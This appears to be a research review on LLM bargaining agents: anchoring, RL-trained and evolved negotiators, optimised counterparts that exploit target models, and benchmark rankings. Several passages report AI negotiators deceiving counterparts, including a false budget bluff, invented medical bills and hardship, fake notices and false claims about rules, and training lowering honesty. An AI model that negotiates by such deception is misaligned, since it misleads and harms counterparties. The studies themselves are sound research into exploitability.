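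$$p_k = a + \frac{p_0 - a}{2^k}$$

A seller with a cost of 40 that opens at 80 and keeps splitting the difference with a buyer fixed at 20 would drop to 50 and then to 35. Each step looks like an ordinary compromise, but the second would have the seller offering to sell at a loss. The buyer's fixed price determines where the concessions end, and the seller's only protection is to check each price against its own cost.

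Real models do not follow the formula exactly, but GPT-4 applied the habit where it made no sense. When Bianchi and colleagues gave the buyer a valuation about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference.

The opening price also affected the final price. Across 100 games, the correlation between them was 0.716, where 1 would mean the two always rose together. A stubborn counterpart gets this anchoring effect and then repeats its opening price on every turn.

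A model may also have learned the wrong rule from textbooks. In the classic ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other refuses, both get nothing, so it is rational to accept any positive amount. Bianchi and colleagues offered GPT-4 every split of 10 units, 20 times each, and it accepted practically anything above zero, sometimes mentioning the ultimatum game by name. They then added a turn before the final proposal. Accepting any positive amount was still rational, since refusing still meant getting nothing, but GPT-4 now rejected unfair splits, and did so more often the less it was offered.

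This suggests that GPT-4 recognised a famous game in the original version rather than working out the answer. The rule it had learned is correct only when refusing is worth nothing. With an outside option worth 45, a model that still accepts any positive amount will take the kind of offer that Tough makes. Nobody has shown that the Claude agents did this, but an experimenter could test it by changing only the value of the outside option. A model that compares the offer with the outside option should stop accepting once the outside option is worth more.

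The tone of the messages is unlikely to explain Tough's results, since its rule specifies only an offer. Personas carry a risk that Tough avoids. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), which reused NegotiationArena's buying and selling game, notes that a show of desperation may briefly make the other side concede, but that too much emotional pressure can provoke resistance.

Part of the weakness can also come from the prompt. Smithline and colleagues found that blatant mistakes became less common as they added strategic guidance to the prompt.

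### Newer models against stubborn opponents

The models in the tournament date from early 2025 or before, and later studies have not repeated the Tough test in the same form. The closest comparison is a scripted counterpart in Liu's 2026 benchmark that refused to move. It lowered the average success rate three times as much as it raised breaches of duty, so most of the damage probably came from missing deals, or from failing to walk away when no acceptable deal existed, rather than from accepting terms that broke the client's limits. These failures are milder than that of the two Claude agents, but Liu's negotiations did not require models to add up the value of a bundle.

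Newer Claude models can still try to accept losing offers. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models trade and bargain with copies of themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own value or cost, and a safeguard blocked such trades. It made this mistake against an ordinary copy of itself, without a stubborn opponent. However, Liang and Xu found no losing deals among flagship models in their supply contracts, which suggests that the problem depends on the model and the game.

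Newer models can also be stubborn counterparts, and the losses resemble those when two Toughs meet. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. When every agent knew everyone's exact values and costs, several models demanded more, and many trades that would have benefited both sides failed. Agents running on xAI's Grok 4.7 got 97% of the available gains when they knew only the order of the values and costs, but 62% when they knew the exact figures. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from about 95% to 64%. A seller that knows how much a buyer can pay has a reason to hold out for that price, but if the buyer also holds out for the lowest price the seller can accept, they don't trade and neither gains anything.

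A company can make its agent negotiate more firmly with a small change to the prompt. Liang and Xu told their agents how costly delay was to each side, and this stated patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. The figure in the prompt need not match what delay costs the company, so the company can tell its agent to be more patient than the company is. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

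*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared language models with hand-built negotiators more elaborate than Tough. Programs that calculated their offers from probabilities took up to 80% of the greatest possible surplus, while agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 62%. Opponents often rejected the programs' self-interested offers, but the accepted ones earned enough to make up for the rejections. Tough takes the same approach to an extreme, and most opponents accept too few of its offers for it to come out ahead.

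de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, entered nine open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in a simulated freight market alongside nine kinds of conventional negotiating program. The models lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. These programs were not simple rules: one optimised its expected gain, and the other had learned to imitate good offers. One of the defeats also had little to do with bargaining. DeepSeek-R1, in its 70-billion-parameter version, found a trading partner only 2.5% of the time because its answers took longer than the 90 seconds allowed on the researchers' single-GPU workstation.

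The freight market could not have reproduced Tough's result against Claude. Its rules let an agent accept an offer only if the price was within the agent's own limits, so no model could make Claude's mistake of accepting a price outside them. Stubbornness was also riskier than in a two-party game, because each shipper negotiated with several carriers at once and a matching step then favoured the cheapest. A carrier that held out for a high price could lose the business to a rival.

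MiCRO is a simple negotiation strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent. According to work by de Jonge, cited by De Avila-Armenta and colleagues, it outperformed the strongest agents from four editions of the ANAC competition by exploiting regularities in the competition's bargaining problems. Those agents were conventional programs, so MiCRO's success is better evidence about the test problems than about any weakness in language models. A researcher who finds that a simple rule beats a model should check whether the rule is also exploiting the test problems, for example by changing the items, values and outside options and running it again.

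*TERMS Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, makes such checks easier because it uses coded counterparts whose private values and behaviour the researchers know exactly. It tested 13 language-model agents, and the frontier models among them reached a deal almost every time one was possible but differed in how much of the surplus they took. A counterpart that never changes its offer would fit well into this kind of test, with the rate of losing deals as the main measure.

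## What changes when the counterpart is trained instead of prompted?

A prompt search rewrites the counterpart's instructions and leaves its model unchanged. Training usually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which word it is likely to write next, but it can also fit a small separate policy that steers an unchanged model. In both kinds of training, the counterpart bargains many times, and behaviour that leads to more profitable deals becomes more common.

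If the opponent stays frozen, training the counterpart is a search for a best response. Like the profit-driven prompt search, it maximises the counterpart's average surplus against that opponent, but it searches over model weights instead of prompts.

### How the weights change

Four of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The counterpart plays the same negotiation several times, with varying results. The program then scores each attempt g against the rest of its group:

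$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here R_g is the reward for the attempt, R̄ is the group's average and σ_R is its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts to buy an item earn 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 of the available surplus. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.3, so the scores are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The program adjusts the weights so that the counterpart is more likely to write what it wrote in the fourth attempt in that situation, and less likely to write what it wrote in the other three.

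Training uses every attempt, whereas a prompt search only identifies which of a few dozen prompts earned the most. Training also takes many more negotiations. The main study below ran 512 per training step for 60 steps, or about 30,000 in total. An attacker could hardly hold that many conversations with a firm's negotiator, so it would need a copy to practise on. A copy is easiest to get if the firm uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

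A trained counterpart is harder to inspect than a prompted one, because researchers can read an optimised prompt but have to infer a trained model's strategy from its transcripts. Like a prompt search, training can only reinforce tactics that the model happens to try.

### A buyer trained on 802 products

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The target was a seller running on a frozen copy of the same model. They took 930 products from a dataset of Amazon prices, trained on 802 and kept 128 for testing. The buyer has a private budget B, the seller has a private cost C, and they have six rounds to agree on a price P. The buyer's reward for a deal is

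$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. One of the products is a bottle of cologne with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, which leaves $32.76 to share. A price of $30 earns the buyer 0.79, and a price of $56 earns nothing. Ending without a deal also earns 0. For some products the budget is below the seller's cost, so any purchase loses money and earns a negative reward. Offering more than the budget, or breaking the required format, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

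Liu and colleagues used a program to intercept any seller reply that would sell below cost, so that the buyer could not profit from a seller's slip. The study therefore measures how much of the surplus a buyer can take, but leaves out the worst kind of exploitation, which is getting the seller to accept a loss.

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. For the cologne it offered $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted. During the first 12 training steps, the buyer learned to open much lower. Its opening offers then became too low, and between steps 12 and 20 many negotiations ended without a deal. The buyer raised its opening offers a little, and more negotiations ended in a deal. From step 30 its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

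Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to increasingly sophisticated persuasion, but the published transcript only weakly supports this. The trained buyer offers $10 for the cologne, and the seller replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, the seller asks for $35, and the buyer falsely says it can pay at most $30. The seller accepts. An extreme opening offer, slow concessions and one bluff would explain this price without any special skill with words. A test that kept the buyer's offers but replaced its messages with neutral ones would show how much the language contributed.

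### Results against familiar and unfamiliar sellers

The table shows each buyer's average reward on the test products, with the share of negotiations that ended in a deal in parentheses.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller (Qwen3-30B) | Begging seller (Qwen3-30B) | Insulting seller (Qwen3-30B) | Unyielding seller (Qwen3-30B) | Ordinary seller (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 (92%) | 0.695 (77%) | 0.499 (73%) | 0.117 (40%) | 0.408 (75%) |
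| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 (92%) | 0.380 (89%) | 0.227 (64%) | 0.026 (7%) | 0.182 (91%) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 (91%) | 0.290 (83%) | 0.067 (63%) | −0.069 (8%) | 0.106 (91%) |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 (73%) | −0.017 (59%) | −0.158 (35%) | −0.369 (1%) | −0.274 (61%) |

Against the ordinary seller, the trained buyer earned almost twice as much as GPT-5.4, the best of the untrained buyers, while closing the same share of deals. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, earned less than half as much as the trained buyer. Training also nearly eliminated offers above the budget, which the buyer had made in 10% of its negotiations before training.

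For the other Qwen3-30B sellers, Liu and colleagues added a short paragraph to the seller's instructions. The begging seller pleads for a better price on every turn, the insulting seller threatens and abuses the buyer, and the unyielding seller refuses almost every offer. Begging lowered the buyers' rewards only slightly. GPT-5.4's reward fell from 0.402 to 0.380, which is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that general-purpose models give in out of "artificial empathy". The unyielding seller lowered rewards far more, and the trained buyer lost 85% of its reward.

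The paper gives two sets of figures for GPT-5.4 in these tests. The table uses the figures from the appendix, while the main text reports 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one. The trained buyer is well ahead in both sets, but its advantage against the unyielding seller ranges from about four times to more than eight times, depending on which set is correct.

### Bargaining skill or the opponent's habits?

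All three of these difficult sellers run on the model that the buyer trained against, so they can't show whether the buyer learned to bargain or learned what makes Qwen3-30B agree. This is clearest with the unyielding seller, where the trained buyer's advantage came from closing 40% of its negotiations, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. In the few deals GPT-5.4 made, it kept at least as much of the surplus. After 30,000 practice negotiations against this seller's model, the trained buyer might well know how to get it to agree.

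The GPT-5.4 seller is a better test because the buyer had never met it. Liu and colleagues take the reward of 0.408 as evidence of a general strategy. It is more than double what the GPT-5.4 buyer earned from the same seller, and that buyer's own reward also fell by more than half, so this seller was harder for everyone. But the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. It seems to have learned a tactic that works on both sellers, and to have set how far to push by what the training seller would tolerate. The rewards and deal rates imply that it took about 54% of the surplus in each deal with the new seller, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4. (The paper prints 0.408 both as the average reward and as the share per deal, which can't be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed.)

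That tactic might rely on the seller's price following the buyer's opening offer. In the cologne transcripts, the seller asked for $60 when the buyer opened at $50 and mentioned $30 when the buyer opened at $10. With a seller like this, a buyer gets a better price by opening with an extreme offer. Many language models respond this way, so a buyer that has learned to exploit the pattern in one seller can use it on others.

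In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy loses when it faces an opponent it didn't train against, a gap they call the static-counterpart mismatch. They trained 9-billion-parameter models to divide a set of items with private values, in a game where both sides get nothing if they don't agree. The table shows each policy's agreement rate multiplied by the value of what it received when it agreed, on a scale where 1 means getting every item every time.

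| Training opponent | Earned from training opponent | Earned from GLM-5.2 | Earned from DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Partner trained at the same time (first agent) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Partner trained at the same time (second agent) | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The policy trained against a small frozen model lost more than half of its earnings against either new opponent. The one trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro lost almost none of its earnings against GLM-5.2, so training against a frozen opponent does not always produce a narrow strategy. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a copy of its own starting model, the arrangement that generalised worst here.

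Wang, Cai and colleagues put more weight on how often each policy reached a deal with a copy of itself. That rate fell from 90% to 56% for the first policy and from 86% to 46% for the second. These drops are weaker evidence than the results against new opponents, because two copies of a competent hard bargainer may also hold out against each other until time runs out.

One remedy is to train both sides together, each with its own weights and reward. In some games, one side plays against an earlier version of the other, so that neither adapts only to its latest partner. Training against a variety of frozen partners was not enough in a second task, where a model phoned simulated customers about buying a car. Training it against three different frozen customers gave a success rate of 64%, compared with 79% and 85% when it trained against a single one.

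Training conditions can matter as much as the opponent. In the freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, a policy trained only on isolated negotiations found far fewer trading partners once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. A version trained alongside rivals avoided that problem but failed because its inputs in the market differed from those in training.

This narrowness is a drawback for a firm that wants one buyer for all its suppliers, but not for a search for the best response to one particular negotiator.

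### Evolving a sequence of emotions

Training need not touch the weights. In the method of Long and colleagues, the buyer's model stays the same, and the search adjusts the buyer's policy, mainly the table of probabilities that sets its next emotion. The score for a negotiation is

$$R = \alpha \cdot \frac{b}{1 + \log e}$$

if it ends in a deal. Here b is the buyer's saving, e is the number of rounds and α is a constant. With α set to 1, a saving of 40% scores 0.143 after six rounds and 0.121 after ten, so the search mildly prefers quick deals.

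The search starts with 20 policies built from random sequences of emotions and runs for five generations. A quarter of the policies survive unchanged. To replace the rest, the program picks parents at random, favouring those with high scores. It cuts two parents' sequences at the same point and swaps the ends, replaces some emotions at random, and then recalculates the table by counting how often each emotion follows another. The pseudocode scores a policy on a single negotiation per generation, so one lucky deal can keep a poor policy in the search.

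Average savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 35.4% after three and 41.7% after five, then levelled off. Over the same five generations, the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 90% to 100%, and their average length fell from 9.5 rounds to 6. Long and colleagues define savings inconsistently, once as a share of the seller's first price and once as a share of the gap between that price and the seller's cost, so the 41.7% is hard to compare with other studies.

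They tested all nine pairings of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyer and seller, and report that the evolved policies saved the most in every one. They show the gains over fixed emotions only in a chart. Their description of it suggests that the sellers responded to different emotions, with GPT-5-mini conceding more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek to sadness and fear. It also suggests that no fixed emotion had much effect on Gemini, but the evolved sequences did.

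The tests used the same three sellers that the policies had evolved against, so the results describe best responses to those sellers and don't show whether the sequences would work on others.

Long and colleagues also write that the optimisation taught sellers to manipulate buyers, for example with invented deadlines. But only the buyers evolved, and the sellers had no emotional instructions, so the sellers' pressure tactics must have come from the models themselves. The published dialogues do show buyers manipulating sellers. One buyer gets a $3,000 car for $2,500 after claiming to have spent its money on medical bills, and another says it will skip meals to afford a chandelier. The search adjusted only the buyers' emotions, and the model made up the hardship.

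### When the reward leaves something out

Training makes a counterpart better at whatever the reward measures, and a small omission from the reward can undo the training. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, then trained against a frozen GPT-4.1 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Imitation made the models tougher. The 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%, but the 14-billion-parameter seller closed only 49% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning then brought the buyer's share back down to 20% and the seller's deal rate back up to 99%.

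The 8-billion-parameter seller agreed to deals in 4% of negotiations where no deal could benefit both sides. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%. The rate reached 6.5% against o3-mini, which the seller had not trained against. The paper attributes these deals to a reward that gave no points for profit either when the model walked away or when it accepted a losing deal. Closing a deal could therefore never score worse than refusing, even when refusing was right. The reward used by Liu and colleagues scores a losing deal below no deal. The two studies also differ in their models and opponents, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in results.

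Miceli-Barone and colleagues show what happens to behaviour that the reward ignores. They trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over cheap goods such as rice and salt, with the trained agent's share of the surplus as the only reward. Each side submits an offer and a message at the same time, and if the offers cross, the price is halfway between them. The trained side knew both reservation values, and the untrained opponent knew only its own. They trained with both GRPO and CISPO, a variant that limits the size of each update differently. The judge model again scored honesty and trust from 0 to 4.

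| Trained side | Method | Price shift in its favour (share of surplus) | Change in its honesty | Change in its trust when neither side knew the other's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 | +0.12 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 | −0.65 |

Training made both roles much stronger against the untrained model and lowered their honesty scores. Trained sellers became less trusting, while trained buyers became more trusting. The increase for buyers was small, but it appeared in about ten separate training runs.

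The CISPO seller did the most harm to the buyer. On average, its deals closed above the buyer's limit, and the buyer's average result fell from 63% of the surplus to a loss of 3%. But its aggression also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller, so it gained less from training, an average of 18% of the surplus compared with 31%. Testing a buyer only against the most profitable seller would therefore have missed the larger loss.

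The lower honesty scores may partly reflect more aggressive prices rather than more lies. In one example, an untrained seller asks $5.50 for a bag of salt and writes that it is happy to offer a fair price. A trained seller asks $7 for the same bag, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, with an almost identical message about fairness. The judge gave the untrained seller a 2 and the trained seller a 0. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also conclude that the offers changed while the language stayed bland. The size of the drop also depends on the training recipe. The main runs ranked the attempts in each group instead of using their raw rewards, and without this step the CISPO buyer's honesty fell half as much.

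They also trained one set of weights to play both roles against itself. Prices generally moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at an even split. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, which reduced the two sides' combined gains.

### Selection without an objective

In all of these studies, someone chose profit as the goal. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which nobody gave a profit goal to the agents or to the model that rewrote their prompts. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Agents that went bankrupt left the market, and the rewriting model replaced each one by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.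 It was told only to vary the text. The agents knew nothing about the payment rule and got no feedback.

In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The average agent initially wrote 309 tokens per question, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less survived longer, and by the last round the average had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy fell to 10%, because the model gets this kind of arithmetic right mostly by writing out the steps. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation".

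Rewriting alone does not explain the fall in accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version in which agents exited at random, and accuracy rose to 67%, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent remaining at the end descended from a single starting prompt.

The agents never bargained or even communicated, so the study is only indirect evidence about negotiators. But the process is similar to the profit-driven prompt search, and a company could run it by accident. A company that regularly drops the negotiating prompts that save the least and copies the ones that save the most will keep prompts that work by inventing medical bills along with those that work by opening low. In Pilgrim and colleagues' first market, where wrong answers carried a fine, the same process made the agents more accurate, which suggests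 that the drift depends on what the customer checks.

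## Do models that get good deals on average also resist exploitation?

A firm choosing a model to bargain for it would normally pick the one with the best results in ordinary negotiations. That works only if the same model also loses little to a counterpart optimised against it. Wang and colleagues tested six models both ways, and in three of their four games the ranking on ordinary results did not predict the ranking against optimised counterparts.

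### Rankings before and after the search

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With six models, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. The table shows the calculation for the 100-point game. The target that gave the counterpart the least ranks first.

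| Target | Place against the plain counterpart | Place against the optimised counterpart | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 34, so ρ is 1 − 34/35, or 0.03. GPT-OSS-120B fell from second place to last, and GLM-4.6 rose from last place to third. The next table gives ρ for all four games, calculated here from the published averages.

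| Game | Rank correlation | Counterpart's average before the search, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 100-point game | 0.03 | 20.25 to 22.00 |
| First-price auction | 0.09 | 4.45 to 14.49 |
| Bilateral trade | 0.94 | 17.85 to 29.10 |
| Project funding | −0.26 | 14.50 to 21.00 |

With only six models, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The starting scores in the plain version of the 100-point game are also nearly tied, so their ranking could predict little about resistance to exploitation. A five-point concession in one of a model's 20 episodes changes its average by 0.25 points, and GPT-5.2 led GPT-OSS-120B by only that much. If GPT-OSS-120B had conceded five more points in each of seven episodes, it would have started last instead of second, and the correlation would have been 0.60.

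Bilateral trade separated the models much better. Assuming every episode ended in a deal, the plain buyer paid GPT-5.2 about $62 for the chip rental and GPT-OSS-120B about $51. The order after the search was almost the same, with only MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.6 swapping places. Only six of the 720 possible orders of six models match a given order at least this closely, so a match like this would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in one game and about 3% of the time in at least one of four games.

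One possible reason is that the search did not need a new kind of tactic in bilateral trade. Four of the six message clusters in that game were hard bargaining, which is roughly a tougher version of the test an ordinary buyer gives a seller. In the 100-point game, the largest losses probably came from false claims about the rules and fake notices, which the plain counterpart never tried.

The auction is the better evidence that ordinary results can mislead. Luck does not easily explain the six starting scores, which span 10 points, because the average over 20 auctions typically varies by about 1.7 points when both bidders bid 15. Kimi-K2 gave the plain counterpart the least profit but dropped to fourth after the search. Qwen3-32B rose from last to second, although its score after the search is imprecise. A bidder can limit an ordinary rival's profit by bidding high, but that does not protect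 the bidder from a message that persuades it to bid 1.

In project funding, the starting scores probably don't measure resistance to exploitation. An even split of the cost gives each side 20, so an average of 14.50 against GPT-OSS-120B suggests that several projects went unfunded. That low average put GPT-OSS-120B in first place before the search. After the search, it paid the whole cost every time and came last.

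The models' rankings in the four games agree much more after the search than before it. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.29 before the search to 0.77 after it (also calculated here). Four random rankings would average 0.25. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B came last in all four games, and GPT-5.2 came first in three and second in the other. How easily a model can be exploited therefore looks like a fairly stable property of the model, which results from the plain games mostly did not reveal. Some of the consistency may come from the attacking side, because GPT-5.2 played the counterpart in every game and the search used the same procedure.

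### How often a target refuses, and what it accepts

The counterpart's average depends on how often the target agrees and how bad the accepted deals are for the target. In the 100-point game, adding the target's own average separates the two, because the two sides' payoffs total 40 when they make a deal and 0 when they don't. For GPT-5.2, the averages add up to 26, which implies about 13 deals in 20 episodes if both averages come from the same episodes. For the other five targets, they add up to exactly 40, so those targets accepted a deal every time.

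| Target | Episodes with a deal | Target's average surplus per deal | Target's average surplus per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 20 of 20 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20 of 20 | −15.25 | −15.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20 of 20 | −17.85 | −17.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 13 of 20 | about −20 | −13.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 of 20 | −24.45 | −24.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | −25.00 | −25.00 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first by the counterpart's profit, second by the target's loss per episode, and fourth by loss per deal. When models are ranked by loss per episode, the correlation with the plain results drops from 0.03 to −0.14.

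Which column matters depends on whether the counterpart can try again after a refusal. If it can't, GPT-5.2's seven refusals saved its owner money. But a supplier that can open a new conversation would need only about 1.5 attempts on average to get GPT-5.2 to accept 90/10, so its owner would lose 20 on nearly every contract despite the refusals. Kimi-K2 never refused, but it lost little because its counterpart settled for about 72/28.

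### Taking money and keeping it

A model's overall score in a tournament reflects both what it takes from others and what it gives away. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) rates models separately on getting money and on keeping it. One model plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser and has up to ten turns to get money from a target model, which has just won $100 in a lottery and is told to be a savvy consumer. A third model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, reads each reply and counts only money that the target hands over immediately. Eight models played every other model five times in each role, for 280 games in total.

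Each model has two Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. After a game, the counterpart's rating R changes to

$$R' = R + 24\,(S - \mathbb{E}[S])$$

where S is the fraction of the $100 that it extracted and 𝔼[S] is the fraction that the two ratings predicted. The target has its own rating, which rises when it keeps more than expected. The last two columns of the table come from the published results for each pairing.

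| Model | Place at extracting | Place at keeping | Average share lost | Share lost to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 5 | 18% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 3 | 12% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 4 | 17% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 6 | 21% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 2 | 13% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 8 | 37% | 65% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 8 | 7 | 34% | 56% |

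The rank correlation between extracting money and keeping it is 0.33, and a correlation this strong would often arise by chance (p = 0.42). Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, but eight models are too few to establish that. The Pearson correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of ranks, is 0.63. GPT-5.2's fifth place at extracting also means little, because only three rating points separate fourth place from sixth. Still, DeepSeek V3.2 was the best at extracting money and only average at keeping it, so a firm can't infer one ability from the other.

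Every model had a higher rating for keeping money than for extracting it, by 216 points on average. Sakhawat and Sadab call this a systematic defensive advantage, but the gap is mostly another way of expressing that targets gave away about 20% of their money, where equal ratings would predict half. The target can keep everything by saying no, without penalty, so an agent that always walks away would get a perfect result here, as it does in the 100-point game.

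In the tournament, the models that lost least on average also tended to lose least to their worst opponent (rank correlation 0.83, calculated here), which gives some support for using ordinary results. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the worst opponent's games count towards the average. The worst opponent was DeepSeek V3.2 for three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash for two, Llama 3.3 for two and Llama 4 for one. A summary table in *AREG* lists DeepSeek V3.2 as the worst opponent for seven of the eight models, which contradicts the results for each pairing.

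None of these opponents had adapted to its target, and GPT-5.2's results suggest that adaptation matters a lot. In *AREG*, GPT-5.2 never lost more than 10% of its money to an opponent, and it kept all of it in 66% of its games. Against the opponent that Wang and colleagues optimised, it accepted a split of roughly 90/10 that left it with the smaller share in 13 of 20 episodes. The games differ, but *AREG* also put less effort into its attacks. It gave every opponent the same short prompt, which ruled out pressure, threats and deception. The opponents still invented names, organisations and stories of hardship, but no program selected the stories that worked.

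Targets that asked for proof or credentials kept more money (a correlation of 0.38 with success), while targets that refused outright kept slightly less (−0.14). Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that a request for proof interrupts the pitch, whereas a flat "no" invites another argument. The negative correlation could also arise because targets refuse most often when the other side is pressing hardest. Appeals to authority were slightly counterproductive for the counterpart, although fake authority appears in ten of the 21 clusters that the profit-driven search produced. Asking for credentials is a natural defence against an invented charity but doesn't help against hard bargaining.

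### Does a more capable model lose less?

In ordinary bargaining, more capable models make fewer outright mistakes. The flagship models that Liang and Xu tested avoided losing deals and captured 98.9% of the greatest possible joint gain in supply contracts, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier. Most of the weakest tier's losing deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, its two models that do not reason before answering. They made losing deals in 36.2% and 20.0% of their negotiations, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason. Because the two non-reasoning models are also the oldest, Liang and Xu do not treat reasoning as the proven cause.

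A low rate of losing deals did not guarantee resistance to an optimised counterpart. Qwen3-32B is in the middle tier, which made almost no losing deals in the supply negotiations. But in the 100-point game, it accepted splits close to 95/5 in nearly every episode after the search.

Capability also had little to do with how the two sides divided the gain. Liang and Xu attribute to capability 66% of the explained variation in joint gains, but only 8% of that in the buyer's share. Among one company's models, the stronger one did take more. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. This pattern did not hold between companies. The table shows how much of the surplus each flagship took against a copy of itself and, on average, against the other two.

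| Model | Buying from its copy | Buying from the other two | Selling to its copy | Selling to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 9% | 27% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took 91% when bargaining against a copy of itself, because the seller gave in so easily. Against other sellers it took 60%, less than Gemini 3 Pro, and as a seller it kept only 27%. A model's share when it buys from a copy of itself therefore reflects both its strength as a buyer and its weakness as a seller. A firm that tested only one role could pick the model most likely to give money away in the other. All three models are flagships that made no losing deals, so counting losing deals would not have revealed Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller.

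The choice of ordinary test also changes the ranking. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models against one another in cases from a business-school negotiation course. Some cases involve only a price, while others involve several terms, such as salary, start date and location, that the two sides can trade against one another. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the cases with several terms and eleventh in the price negotiation. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.26 (calculated here), with 13 models instead of six. This makes the low correlations before and after the search less surprising, since two ordinary tests can disagree almost as much.

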